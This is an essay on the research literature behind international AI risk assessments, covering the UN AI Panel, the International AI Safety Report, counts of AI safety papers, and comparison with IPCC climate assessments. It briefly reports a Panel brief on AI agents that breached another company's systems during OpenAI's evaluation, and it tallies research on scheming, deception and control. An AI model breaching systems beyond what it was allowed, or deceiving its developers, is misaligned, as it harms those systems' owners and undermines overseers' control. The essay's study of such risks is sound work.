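# The Scientific Evidence Base for International Assessments of AI Risk

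## Scientific assessments and the bodies that assess AI risk

A scientific assessment gives policymakers an expert judgement of what existing research shows, how sure the experts are of it and where they disagree. Governments have relied on such assessments for decades, most famously in climate policy, when a decision depends on technical findings that few officials can check for themselves. International groups now write them about artificial intelligence too. Much of this work concerns the risks of advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, including agents that act on their own. These groups mostly review existing evidence, so their conclusions can be no better than their evidence base, which is all the studies, data and documented events available to them.

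### Assessment, research, review and advice

Two findings about jobs help show how an assessment differs from original research and from a literature review. In a July 2026 report, the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited research showing that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI. It also cited Danish data showing effects near zero on employment, hours and wages. Both findings are original research, since researchers gathered data and estimated a quantity that was not previously known. A literature review would combine the two with other published economic research on the question and describe the methods and results, mainly for economists.

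The Panel went further and judged the gap between the countries to be evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Elsewhere in the report, it listed labour-market effects among the topics on which current research allows no clear conclusion. A policy adviser would go on to recommend a measure such as wage insurance for young workers.

A minister needs the judgement, which is also the part most open to dispute. The American figure covers young people in exposed jobs. The Panel mentions no such restriction for the Danish figure, so the researchers may have looked at different groups of workers. An assessment therefore depends on its authors' judgement in a way that a review does not. Governments that disagree with one another have to be willing to trust the same experts, and the experts have to be open about how confident they are.

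The UN General Assembly asked the Panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula close to the one climate assessors use. A finding is policy-relevant if it bears on a choice governments face. For instance, the Panel reports that AI models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, which matters to any health ministry thinking of buying a chatbot. Experts may also set out the options and the evidence on how each has worked. But they may not tell the ministry which option to take, because that depends on how much risk a society will accept and who should pay, and research cannot settle either question.

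The line between assessing evidence and recommending policy is hard to hold. The Panel also wrote that "proactive investment is needed" in AI for the global South, and it called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, states and scientists. Neither remark is an instruction, but both favor a course of action, and in the second a UN body more or less recommends a UN platform. Politicians are free to urge action. At the launch of the report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News' *'The science is here'*.

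### The climate model

The model for these bodies and their assessments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), established in 1988. Scientists write its reports from published research, and other experts and governments review the drafts. Governments also help define the questions at the start, and their delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line at the end. The scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence and for the integrity of the conclusions. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains the reasoning in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. An assessment loses scientific credibility if governments are too involved, but policymakers ignore the findings if scientists work in complete isolation from governments. The process is slow, with cycles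 of six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate politics has grown more bitter.

Neither of the main AI bodies adopted the step in which government delegates approve the summary. Their authors have the final say on the text, so they can publish within months, and no delegation can weaken a sentence it dislikes. But governments can more easily dismiss an unwelcome finding as someone else's opinion when their own delegates have not approved it.

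### The International AI Safety Report

The older of the two efforts began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there wanted a shared account of the science, and the British government commissioned one, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out on 17 May 2024, just before a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit, under its current name, the *International AI Safety Report*. The next appeared in February 2026, ahead of the summit in India. Because the editions are timed to the summits and research doesn't follow that schedule, the team also issues shorter Key Updates between editions.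 One in October 2025 covered advances in what AI systems can do, and the *Second key update* (2025), published that November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

The scope has shrunk. The 2025 edition took in bias, privacy, copyright and the environmental effects of AI. For the 2026 edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped these and kept to what they call emerging risks, "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They sort them into three groups:

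- malicious use, which covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons;
- malfunctions, from plain unreliability to a loss of human control over AI systems;
- systemic risks, meaning effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

The cut was partly meant to complement the UN Panel, which covers the broader concerns. But it also moved the report away from long-studied subjects such as bias and privacy and towards subjects with a short research record. Bengio acknowledges the high uncertainty in these newer subjects and argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable there. He may well be right, but the report now depends most on the literature in the areas where it is newest.

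More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Many work at universities, and others at think tanks and research organisations, including Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing and AI capabilities, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior advisers, civil society organisations and companies. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products are among the systems the report assesses. The writers had full discretion over the text and took up comments where they thought it appropriate. They make no specific policy recommendations. Their stated aim is to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting for better evidence that may come too late.

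Governments take part in this process through an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives only technical feedback. Bengio and colleagues list nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the European Union, the OECD and the UN. They list none from the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, although researchers at American universities did a substantial part of the writing.

### The UN Panel

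The UN's own scientific panel on AI grew out of the work of a temporary policy advisory group, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres convened in 2023. In its final report, in 2024, the group recommended that the UN set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue among states. Member states committed to both in the Global Digital Compact that September. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created them by consensus in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

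The four-page resolution provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two of any nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The Panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual summary report, and to add thematic briefs (short assessments of a single issue) when it sees a need. The General Assembly wrote very little about working methods. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Oweke writes that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on fuller rules. In the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of all member states decides how authors prepare and approve reports.

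More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The General Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. UN staff support the panel but do not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve its findings.

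The Panel then had about three months to write. It held one three-day plenary in person and more than 60 meetings online, and published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva the following week. The reference list has 386 entries, but several works appear more than once (an OECD volume on school performance appears three times), a small sign of haste. Members affirmed a "broad consensus" but did not have to endorse every point. The resolution allows the Panel to consult outside experts informally but sets no procedure for outside review, and the Panel describes the report as a foundation for wider consultation. In that respect, the report is less tested than the *International AI Safety Report*, whose drafts went through several groups of readers.

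It is also much broader. Its seven domains run from AI science and economics to human rights, culture and child safety, and it had to weigh benefits along with harms. Only part of it deals with the risks of advanced AI. It does not cover military uses, because the General Assembly confined the Panel to the non-military domain. This limit excludes autonomous weapons and, as the Panel reads it, the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies to the extent that it concerns the military domain. When Guterres renewed a call for a ban on autonomous weapons in November 2026, this was one of the gravest AI questions before governments, but the UN's scientific body on AI is not allowed to offer evidence on it.

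The two bodies overlap more than their origins suggest. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, both members of the Panel, were senior advisers on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The Panel cites that report repeatedly, including for its statement of the evidence dilemma and for the claim that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. When the two bodies agree, they are therefore not providing two independent readings of the evidence.

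### Since September 2026

The Panel has moved on to thematic briefs. It announced one on 21 September 2026, under the heading *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, about AI agents that breached another company's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them. A second, on how countries can build AI capacity, followed on 22 November. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel concluded that countries can run or adapt openly available models, or build narrow systems for particular tasks, instead of training the most advanced models themselves. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, adds that users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. Briefs like these let the Panel keep up with events, but Oweke notes that they face less scientific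 scrutiny than the annual report. The Panel released the September brief as an "advance unedited version".

The November brief came out a day before a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Guterres cited it there, particularly on the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that, at the close, he called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. The call came from him rather than the Panel, in line with their intended division of labour. It still makes the Panel's scientific work more consequential, since negotiators of such a framework would presumably turn to its findings first.

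The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*. The UN describes the Panel as a standing body, but the General Assembly left open whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. It may decide when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Other groups assess AI without a government mandate, including Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which issued a report in November 2026.

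### What the research would have to provide

Whether the literature can support assessments of AI risk depends on five questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next. The first is how much research on the risks of advanced AI exists. The second is what kind of research it is, since a large literature could still consist mostly of company reports and papers that no independent referee has read. The third is whether the tests measure the danger in question. Even a careful, well-refereed study can fail to do this, for example by testing how well a model answers biology exam questions when the worry is whether it would help a novice make a weapon. The fourth is whether researchers repeat, correct and extend earlier work, because even valid results are of limited use to an assessor if every team starts afresh. The fifth is how much evidence is enough, which depends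 partly on what governments would otherwise rely on, because they will make decisions about AI whatever the state of the research.

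## How large the research literature on advanced AI risk is

Estimates of the number of AI safety articles, made by searching or classifying publication databases, range from about 2,000 to about 45,000. The gap comes mostly from disagreement about what belongs to the field. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that AI safety has no leading journal and no category of its own in the main research repositories, so anyone counting must first decide what to include. One person may include a paper on why a vision system mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, while another may include only papers on whether an AI system might deceive its developers.

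### Drawing the boundary

A keyword search is the easiest way to count papers, but a loose one can make the field look much larger than it is. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) took papers on generative AI from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. Its first pass labelled a paper "AI safety & reliability" if the title or abstract contained any one of 23 terms, which included "governance" and "oversight" but also "control", "testing" and "evaluation". Almost every machine-learning paper evaluates something, so such a list is too broad to use alone, and the study followed it with a second stage.

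*RAFT* (2021), a benchmark of how well language models classify texts after seeing a few examples, uses a far stricter rule. In one of its tasks, a paper counts as safety research only if concern about transformative AI motivated it. Transformative AI here means AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A paper doesn't count if the researchers would probably have written it without that concern. This generally excludes articles on the safety of self-driving cars and includes articles on the foundations of decision theory for artificial general intelligence. The rule suits its purpose of helping researchers who share the concern find each other's work, but it would serve an assessor badly because a finding about how models fail is just as useful whatever motivated it.

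The choice of database also affects how much research a search finds. *AI safety* (2020), an early bibliometric survey, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work in eleven areas, from AI policy to reward hacking (a system scoring well on its stated goal in a way nobody wanted). Web of Science had little on such a new subject. Google Scholar had a lot, including important preprints, but the quality varied widely.

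### The widest count

ETO defines AI safety research about as broadly as is workable. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that researchers published about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research, and that output grew by 312% over the period. The articles come from ETO's Merged Academic Corpus, which combines five data sources and covers more than 280 million journal articles, preprints and similar works. ETO counted only articles with English titles and abstracts, so the total omits research published solely in Chinese. It also omits any research that companies and armed forces don't publish.

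ETO defines AI safety research as work on getting AI systems to work properly in actual use, with as little unintended harm as possible. The system need not be advanced, so research on a credit-scoring model that discriminates would count, as would research on a self-driving car that can't cope with unfamiliar roads. The notable clusters of papers in an earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, concerned data poisoning (tampering with training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (recognising inputs unlike those a model has trained on).

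But the definition also excludes much of what the assessment bodies write about. A side effect has to follow directly from what a deployed system does, so an article on how widespread AI might destabilise some governments would not count. Research on public policy is also less likely to qualify, even when it discusses AI safety. The count of 45,000 articles is therefore a poor upper limit on the evidence about AI risk. It includes thousands of papers on ordinary machine-learning systems but would exclude most research on jobs or politics.

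To apply the definition, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as AI safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them using the same written definition and agreed with the first reader 75% of the time. There is little reason to expect much more consistency from a model that imitates their judgments.

### How many of the 45,000 belong there

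ETO trained a model on these judgements and ran it over its English-language AI articles. ETO's *Documentation* gives the model a precision of 73.1% (the share of flagged articles that belong) and a recall of 79.8% (the share of articles that belong that the model flags). If both figures held for the whole corpus, about 32,900 of the 45,000 flagged articles would belong and 12,100 would not, and the model would have missed another 8,300 that do. The true total would be about 41,000, fairly close to the number flagged.

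Precision measured on one set of articles doesn't apply to another where safety research is rarer, and ETO tested the model on a set rich in safety papers. The documentation also gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 76.3% for safety articles and 82.5% on average across safety and non-safety articles. The score for non-safety articles must then be 88.7%. These figures are consistent only if about 31% of the test set was safety research and the model wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest.

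ETO estimates that safety research makes up only 2% of all AI research. If 45,000 safety articles are 2% of the total, there are about 2.25 million AI articles. A model that wrongly flags 1% of the other 2.2 million as safety research would add about 22,000 false positives, almost half of the 45,000.

The true error rate across the corpus must be far below 13%, because a 13% rate would have produced nearly 290,000 false hits, and ETO flagged only 45,000 articles in total. Most AI papers have nothing to do with safety and are easy to rule out. The published precision would require a rate of about 0.55%. A test set with such a different mix of papers can't distinguish 0.55% from 1%, but the true number of articles would be nearer 41,000 at 0.55% and nearer 29,000 at 1%.

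The total for AI research is also uncertain. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives about 1.2 million articles for 2017 to 2022. ETO's earlier safety count for the same years was about 30,000, or 2.5% of that total, though ETO wrote 2%. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research from 2019 to 2024, which implies a total of about 2 million. A 1% error rate across 2 million articles would produce about 20,000 false hits. ETO tells readers to treat its numbers as estimates, and a sensible reading of 45,000 is "some tens of thousands".

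### How fast it is growing

Growth of 312% means that output in 2023 was 4.12 times output in 2018, an increase of about 33% a year. ETO's previous edition reported similar growth of 315% from 2017 to 2022. AI research as a whole grew by 121% over those same years, or about 17% a year, so safety's share of it must have nearly doubled. The 2% share given in both editions doesn't show this increase because each is an average over six years. ETO also warns that its data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete, so the real growth was, if anything, probably faster.

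ETO has since moved its window to 2019–2024. Organisations in the United States contributed to 11,829 safety articles in that period, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 in total. Over the same period, researchers published more than 130,000 articles on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and that field grew by 886%. Safety articles with American authors grew by 66%, compared with 365% for China and 1,481% for India. The American share was 40% in the first edition and 30% in the second. Because the editions cover overlapping years, the fall to 21% can't be all real. ETO changed how it identifies authors' organisations in October 2025, which may explain part of it. Even so, the growth rates suggest that an assessor who follows only American work will miss a growing part of the field.

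### Following the citations

Toner and Acharya (2022) made a smaller count before the chatbot era in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, using CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters by their citations. For three kinds of technical research, they looked for clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained related keywords and at least half were about AI. They found 42 clusters, but many covered irrelevant subjects such as spelling correction and electronic health records. After reading samples of titles and abstracts, they kept eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

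Three of the clusters, with 6,154 papers, dealt largely with robustness, the study of systems that work well in general but fail in certain circumstances. Another two, with 5,004 papers, covered interpretability, the effort to make the inner workings of models understandable to people. The remaining 4,039 papers were in clusters on reward learning, where a system learns what its goal should be instead of being given a fixed one.

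The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, or 29% of everything Toner and Acharya found, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. In an early demonstration, researchers altered photos of a school bus and a white dog so slightly that people could see no change, and an image classifier labelled both of them "ostrich". This research is relevant to advanced AI because attackers can trick new models too, but much of it concerns image classifiers that nobody regards as a threat to society.

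Toner and Acharya estimated that between 79% and 96% of the papers in the robustness and interpretability clusters were relevant, which compares well with ETO's classifier. But the clusters can miss relevant research. For instance, a paper on reward learning that mostly cited ordinary machine-learning papers could end up in a cluster that Toner and Acharya had no reason to keep. They called the exercise exploratory, and it covered only three areas.

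### Two conference counts that barely overlap

Counts restricted to the leading AI conferences are smaller but easier to check, because the full list of accepted papers is public. They also cover only peer-reviewed work, which matters to assessors. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove those that didn't belong, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. The count for 2025 is incomplete because the databases did not yet include that year's papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences.

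The newest count, in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), covers 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences over the same years. A language model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Using the context in which words appear avoids some of the errors of a keyword search, where "alignment" can refer to lining up two images and "bias" to a statistical property. The safety class covered only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The model first placed 3,172 papers in this class. A second, more detailed pass removed those in which safety was a side note, leaving 2,182, or 3.1% of the total.

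The two safety totals, 2,874 and 2,182, are similar in size but consist largely of different papers. Silva matched the two datasets by title and found 1,882 shared papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. Silva's model classed only 27% of them as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning with no safety focus, and most of the rest as ethics. The two classifications agreed on 81% of ethics papers.

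Silva traces the disagreement to definitions. Roytburg and Miller followed an older and broader agenda that includes robustness, measuring a model's uncertainty, and formal verification. Some of the papers they counted use the word "safety" in a different sense, as in work on algorithms that learn cautiously. Neither classification is wrong, but the two groups measured different fields, so the fact that both found two or three thousand safety papers does not establish the size of the field.

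Silva chose the narrow definition because it matches the one in AI companies' own safety frameworks, which Silva wanted to criticise. Silva argues that safety research leaves out harm to Black people, and only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Research on discrimination mostly falls into Silva's ethics class, which has 4,226 papers. Together, the safety and ethics classes have 6,408 papers, or 9.2% of everything the ten conferences published.

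Whether to include the ethics papers depends on the assessment's scope. The UN Panel covers human rights, so those papers are part of its evidence base. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy, which excluded much of the larger and more settled literature. The remaining literature is closer to Silva's safety class, although still somewhat wider.

The labels are better than most, though they lean towards inclusion. A second model matched the first on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper and 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was a main aim. The latter is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. A human reader examined 30 disagreements from the screening stage and found that the first model had wrongly kept 18 papers and wrongly dropped none. The choice of venues is a larger limitation. Silva left out workshops, journals, preprints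 and company reports, as well as the conference tracks for new datasets and benchmarks, which probably include many evaluations of AI models.

### A literature from the last two years

Silva's yearly figures show much faster growth than ETO's. The ten conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so the number doubled about once a year. The conferences grew nearly threefold, but safety's share of accepted papers still rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Ethics papers at the same conferences grew by about 31% a year, close to ETO's rate for its broad category. The faster growth seems confined to research on highly capable systems, which hardly existed at conferences before chatbots. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 papers from over 20 AI conferences and also finds the steepest growth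 in safety and robustness.

By the end of 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit, the ten conferences had published only 320 such papers since 2020. They added 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, so 85% of the papers in Silva's count appeared in its last two years. Even with no further growth, they would have added about 1,280 more in 2026, bringing the total to about 3,460. This growth is good news for anyone who worries that the subject is being neglected, but it makes an assessor's work harder because most of the papers are too new for other researchers to have had much time to test them.

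### Research on catastrophe

The literature that deals directly with the worst outcomes is much smaller. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex in July 2024 for every document containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They found 3,437 documents on dangers of every kind, including pandemics and climate change. Many were false hits, because authors also use "existential risk" for unrelated things, such as the threat an illness poses to a person. The team grouped the documents by shared references, removed clusters on other subjects and selected 1,105 documents in ten clusters for review.

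AI is the most common subject, with climate change a close second. The AI cluster is the largest of ten, so it must hold at least a tenth of the documents, and because another cluster is nearly as large, it can't hold much more than half. This gives a range of roughly 110 to 550 documents. Some of them hold that the risk is overstated, and others ask whether digital minds would deserve moral consideration. AI also comes up in several of the other clusters, so both ends of the range are rough.

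A search for two phrases also misses engineering research on deception in AI models that does not mention extinction. Jehn and colleagues accept this limit because they aimed to track research that focuses directly on catastrophe, and they note that the relevant literature is much larger. Still, their count shows that there is little sustained academic writing on the subject. Output across all catastrophic risks grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to just over 150 in 2023. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications. The AI documents that Jehn and colleagues describe are mostly classifications of risk, literature reviews and philosophical arguments, which help assessors define dangers but rarely measure them.

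### Thick and thin topics

An assessor usually needs evidence on a particular danger, so the spread of papers across topics matters more than the total. Silva's model assigned each of the 2,182 safety papers to one of 19 main topics. The table shows 13 of these topics. The other six, which include model monitoring and theoretical work on agents, together contain 84 papers.

| Main topic | What the papers study | Papers |
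|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How models work inside | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 422 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to deliberately misleading inputs | 127 |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protections against misuse | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems whose work people can't easily check | 113 |
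| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Testing for harmful, biased or unreliable output | 91 |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 21 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that hide their aims or mislead people | 14 |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | Checks by people outside the developer | 13 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether models could do serious damage | 11 |
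| Control | Keeping a model safe even if it works against its developers | 2 |
| Biorisk | Help with biological weapons | 1 |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of the papers. In 2020 more than half of the safety papers were about understanding models, and by 2025 most were about attacking or constraining them. Robustness is a smaller category here than in Toner and Acharya's count because Silva moved work on narrow vision systems into the reliability class. Under any definition that includes such systems, robustness and interpretability have the most papers. Assessors can draw on hundreds of papers about whether attackers can get past a model's training.

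Far fewer papers study the dangers themselves. Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. These are among the main topics of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

The figure of 28 is rough. Each paper is counted under only one main topic, so a study of deception that relies on interpretability tools may appear under interpretability. When Silva compared the two language models on broad groups of topics, they disagreed about 15% of the time, and errors of that size could easily double or halve a count of two or eleven. Much of the work on dangerous capabilities also never goes through a conference. For example, Silva cites a study of these capabilities by Mary Phuong and colleagues that is a preprint and so falls outside the count. But even if the true number were ten times higher, these topics would make up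 only about 13% of the safety papers.

Research on societal effects is thin in these counts for a different reason. The people counting safety research tend to exclude it by definition. ETO excludes indirect effects. Silva found that only 246 of the 2,182 safety papers (11%) mention harm to people or social groups anywhere in the abstract, and the share has barely changed since 2020. Adding the 4,226 ethics papers fills only part of the gap. They include 949 on privacy and 883 on the fair allocation of things like loans and jobs, but only 187 on misinformation and public discourse, 58 on labour and data work, and 33 on environmental and societal impact. Economists and political scientists do study AI's effects on work and politics, but they mostly publish outside these conferences. An assessor has to look for that work separately, and no count of AI safety research measures how much of it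 there is.

Paper counts are most misleading as a guide to whether safeguards work. There are 124 papers on safeguards and 422 on red-teaming, but 94% of Silva's safety papers rely on automated metrics, meaning scores that software computes without a person's judgement. Only 0.8% of the safety papers, about 17, draw on evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audit a system. Researchers therefore know a good deal about how often a filter blocks a standard set of harmful requests in the laboratory, but much less about how often it stops a determined person over months of real use, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know.

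A related literature covers safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in older industries have long written them, and AI developers have begun to do the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a systematic review, draws on 112 studies. Few date from before 2020, and the number grew modestly from 2021 to 2023 and then sharply from 2024.

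## How it compares with the evidence behind climate assessments

Climate assessors have far more research to draw on than anyone writing about AI risk. In *A topography of climate change research*, Callaghan, Minx and Forster (2020) searched the Web of Science, a large index of academic work, and found 406,191 publications on climate change up to the end of 2018. Their search misses some small journals, some books, most reports from outside academic publishing, and studies that bear on climate policy but never mention climate change. In May 2026, the IPCC said that about 50,000 papers and studies were being published each year. If that pace has held since 2018, the total will be around 800,000 by the end of 2026.

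Estimates of the size of the climate literature also depend on what is counted. A team led by Khojasteh (2024) searched the same index with different terms and found output growing by more than 10% a year from 1990 to 2021. Updated figures in *The overwhelming growth of climate change science* bring that count to more than 179,000 studies through 2024, perhaps a quarter of what the broader search would have returned by then. Estimates of the AI safety literature vary more, by a factor of more than twenty. Carbon Brief's *Introducing Project Cosmos* describes the climate database with the widest boundary, which the climate news site launched in June 2026. The database starts from the IPCC's reports and follows their references outward, linking millions of publications and authors.

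No assessment cites more than a fraction of this. The IPCC's sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, produced three main reports, each by a separate working group. The IPCC gives a figure of 14,000 publications for Working Group I, which covered the physical science. Chavelli, in *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6*, found 18,030 references across that report's chapters, 13,487 of them unique. Working Group II, on impacts and adaptation, assessed over 34,000 publications, according to a summary from the UN climate convention, the UNFCCC (2022). A companion UNFCCC summary gives over 18,000 for Working Group III, on ways to limit climate change.

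The three figures add up to about 66,000, which is probably too high, because some works appear in more than one report and authors assess publications that they don't end up citing. A rough manual count in *AR6 Quantification*, from TIB, Germany's national library of science and technology, came to about 48,400 references for all seven reports of the cycle. The two totals are hard to reconcile, since the smaller one also covers three special reports and a synthesis report. In *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) write of "tens of thousands" of articles, and the available counts don't support a much more precise figure.

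### From Charney to the first IPCC report

The first climate assessors had very little to cite. In July 1979 nine scientists met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to advise the White House on whether carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the group, and the US National Academy of Sciences published its short report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*. Its main result was an estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in the average surface temperature if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled.

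The group based this estimate mainly on five computer model runs by two teams, one led by Syukuro Manabe at Princeton and the other by James Hansen at NASA. The more realistic runs gave a warming of 2 to 3.5 °C. The scientists then widened this range to allow for errors in the models. They took only 0.5 °C off the bottom because they found no sign of a strong cooling effect that the models had missed. They added 1 °C at the top because they understood high clouds less well. This produced a range of 1.5–4.5 °C, with a most probable value near 3 °C.

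Five runs is a tiny sample, but the group could check them against basic physics. Doubling carbon dioxide traps roughly 4 watts of extra heat per square metre. If nothing else changed, the planet would need to warm by about 1.2 °C to radiate that heat away. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Suppose these feedbacks add a fraction *f* to each degree of warming, and then act again on what they have added. The total warming is then

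1.2 °C ÷ (1 − *f*)

A range of 1.5–4.5 °C corresponds to values of *f* from 0.2 to about 0.73. The formula is a simplification, but it shows why the top of the range is hard to estimate. Raising *f* from 0.20 to 0.25 adds only 0.1 °C of warming, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 adds 0.8 °C.

The next landmark was a conference at Villach, Austria, in October 1985. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, traces the founding of the IPCC to this meeting and an earlier one there in 1980. In 1985, scientists from 29 countries worked from a book-length international review and new calculations showing that methane, nitrous oxide and other gases were together about as important as carbon dioxide. With these gases included, the equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide could come as early as the 2030s. The estimate of climate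 sensitivity stayed at 1.5–4.5 °C. Temperature records showed a rise of 0.3–0.7 °C over the previous century, which fitted the theory, but nobody could yet show that greenhouse gases had caused it.

The IPCC held its first session in November 1988 (*IPCC References*) and completed its first assessment in 1990. Callaghan and colleagues count 1,167 climate publications for the period before that report. Their graph shows 969, but the counts for each period add up to their overall total only with the higher figure. Both figures are probably too low, because the Web of Science has few abstracts from before 1991 and a search for older papers mostly has to match words in the title. Even if the true number was several times higher, a determined team could still have read most of the papers. The IPCC cited about 60% as many studies as the index contained, which implies 600 to 700 sources.

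About 170 scientists contributed to the 1990 report on the physical science. They kept the range of 1.5–4.5 °C, with a best guess of 2.5 °C, and thought firm proof of a human effect on the climate was unlikely for at least a decade. In 1995, the IPCC cautiously concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence".

### What four decades of research bought

In 2021 the IPCC gave climate sensitivity a "likely" range of 2.5–4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C. The best estimate matches the one Charney's group of nine gave in 1979, and the range is half as wide. For most of the years in between, the range barely moved. The IPCC repeated the group's range of 1.5–4.5 °C in its first three assessments, raised the bottom to 2 °C in 2007 and lowered it again to 1.5 °C in 2013. By then researchers had published more than 200,000 papers on climate change, by Callaghan and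 colleagues' count, but the range was the same as in 1979.

The range narrowed once assessors relied less heavily on the spread of the models. For the 2021 report they combined studies of how clouds respond to warming, the temperature record since the 19th century, and evidence of ancient climates such as the last ice age. Each kind of evidence has different weaknesses, and few values of climate sensitivity fit all three. Some of the newest models had a sensitivity above 5 °C, but the assessors discounted such results because the other evidence supported lower values. In the formula, *f* now lies between about 0.52 and 0.70, a span roughly two-thirds narrower than Charney's.

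The two ranges also differ in meaning, because "likely" in an IPCC report means a probability of at least two in three, whereas Charney's group did not say how sure it was. The bottom of the range has risen by one degree, which matters a good deal to governments because a sensitivity of 1.5 °C would have been the strongest argument for waiting to act.

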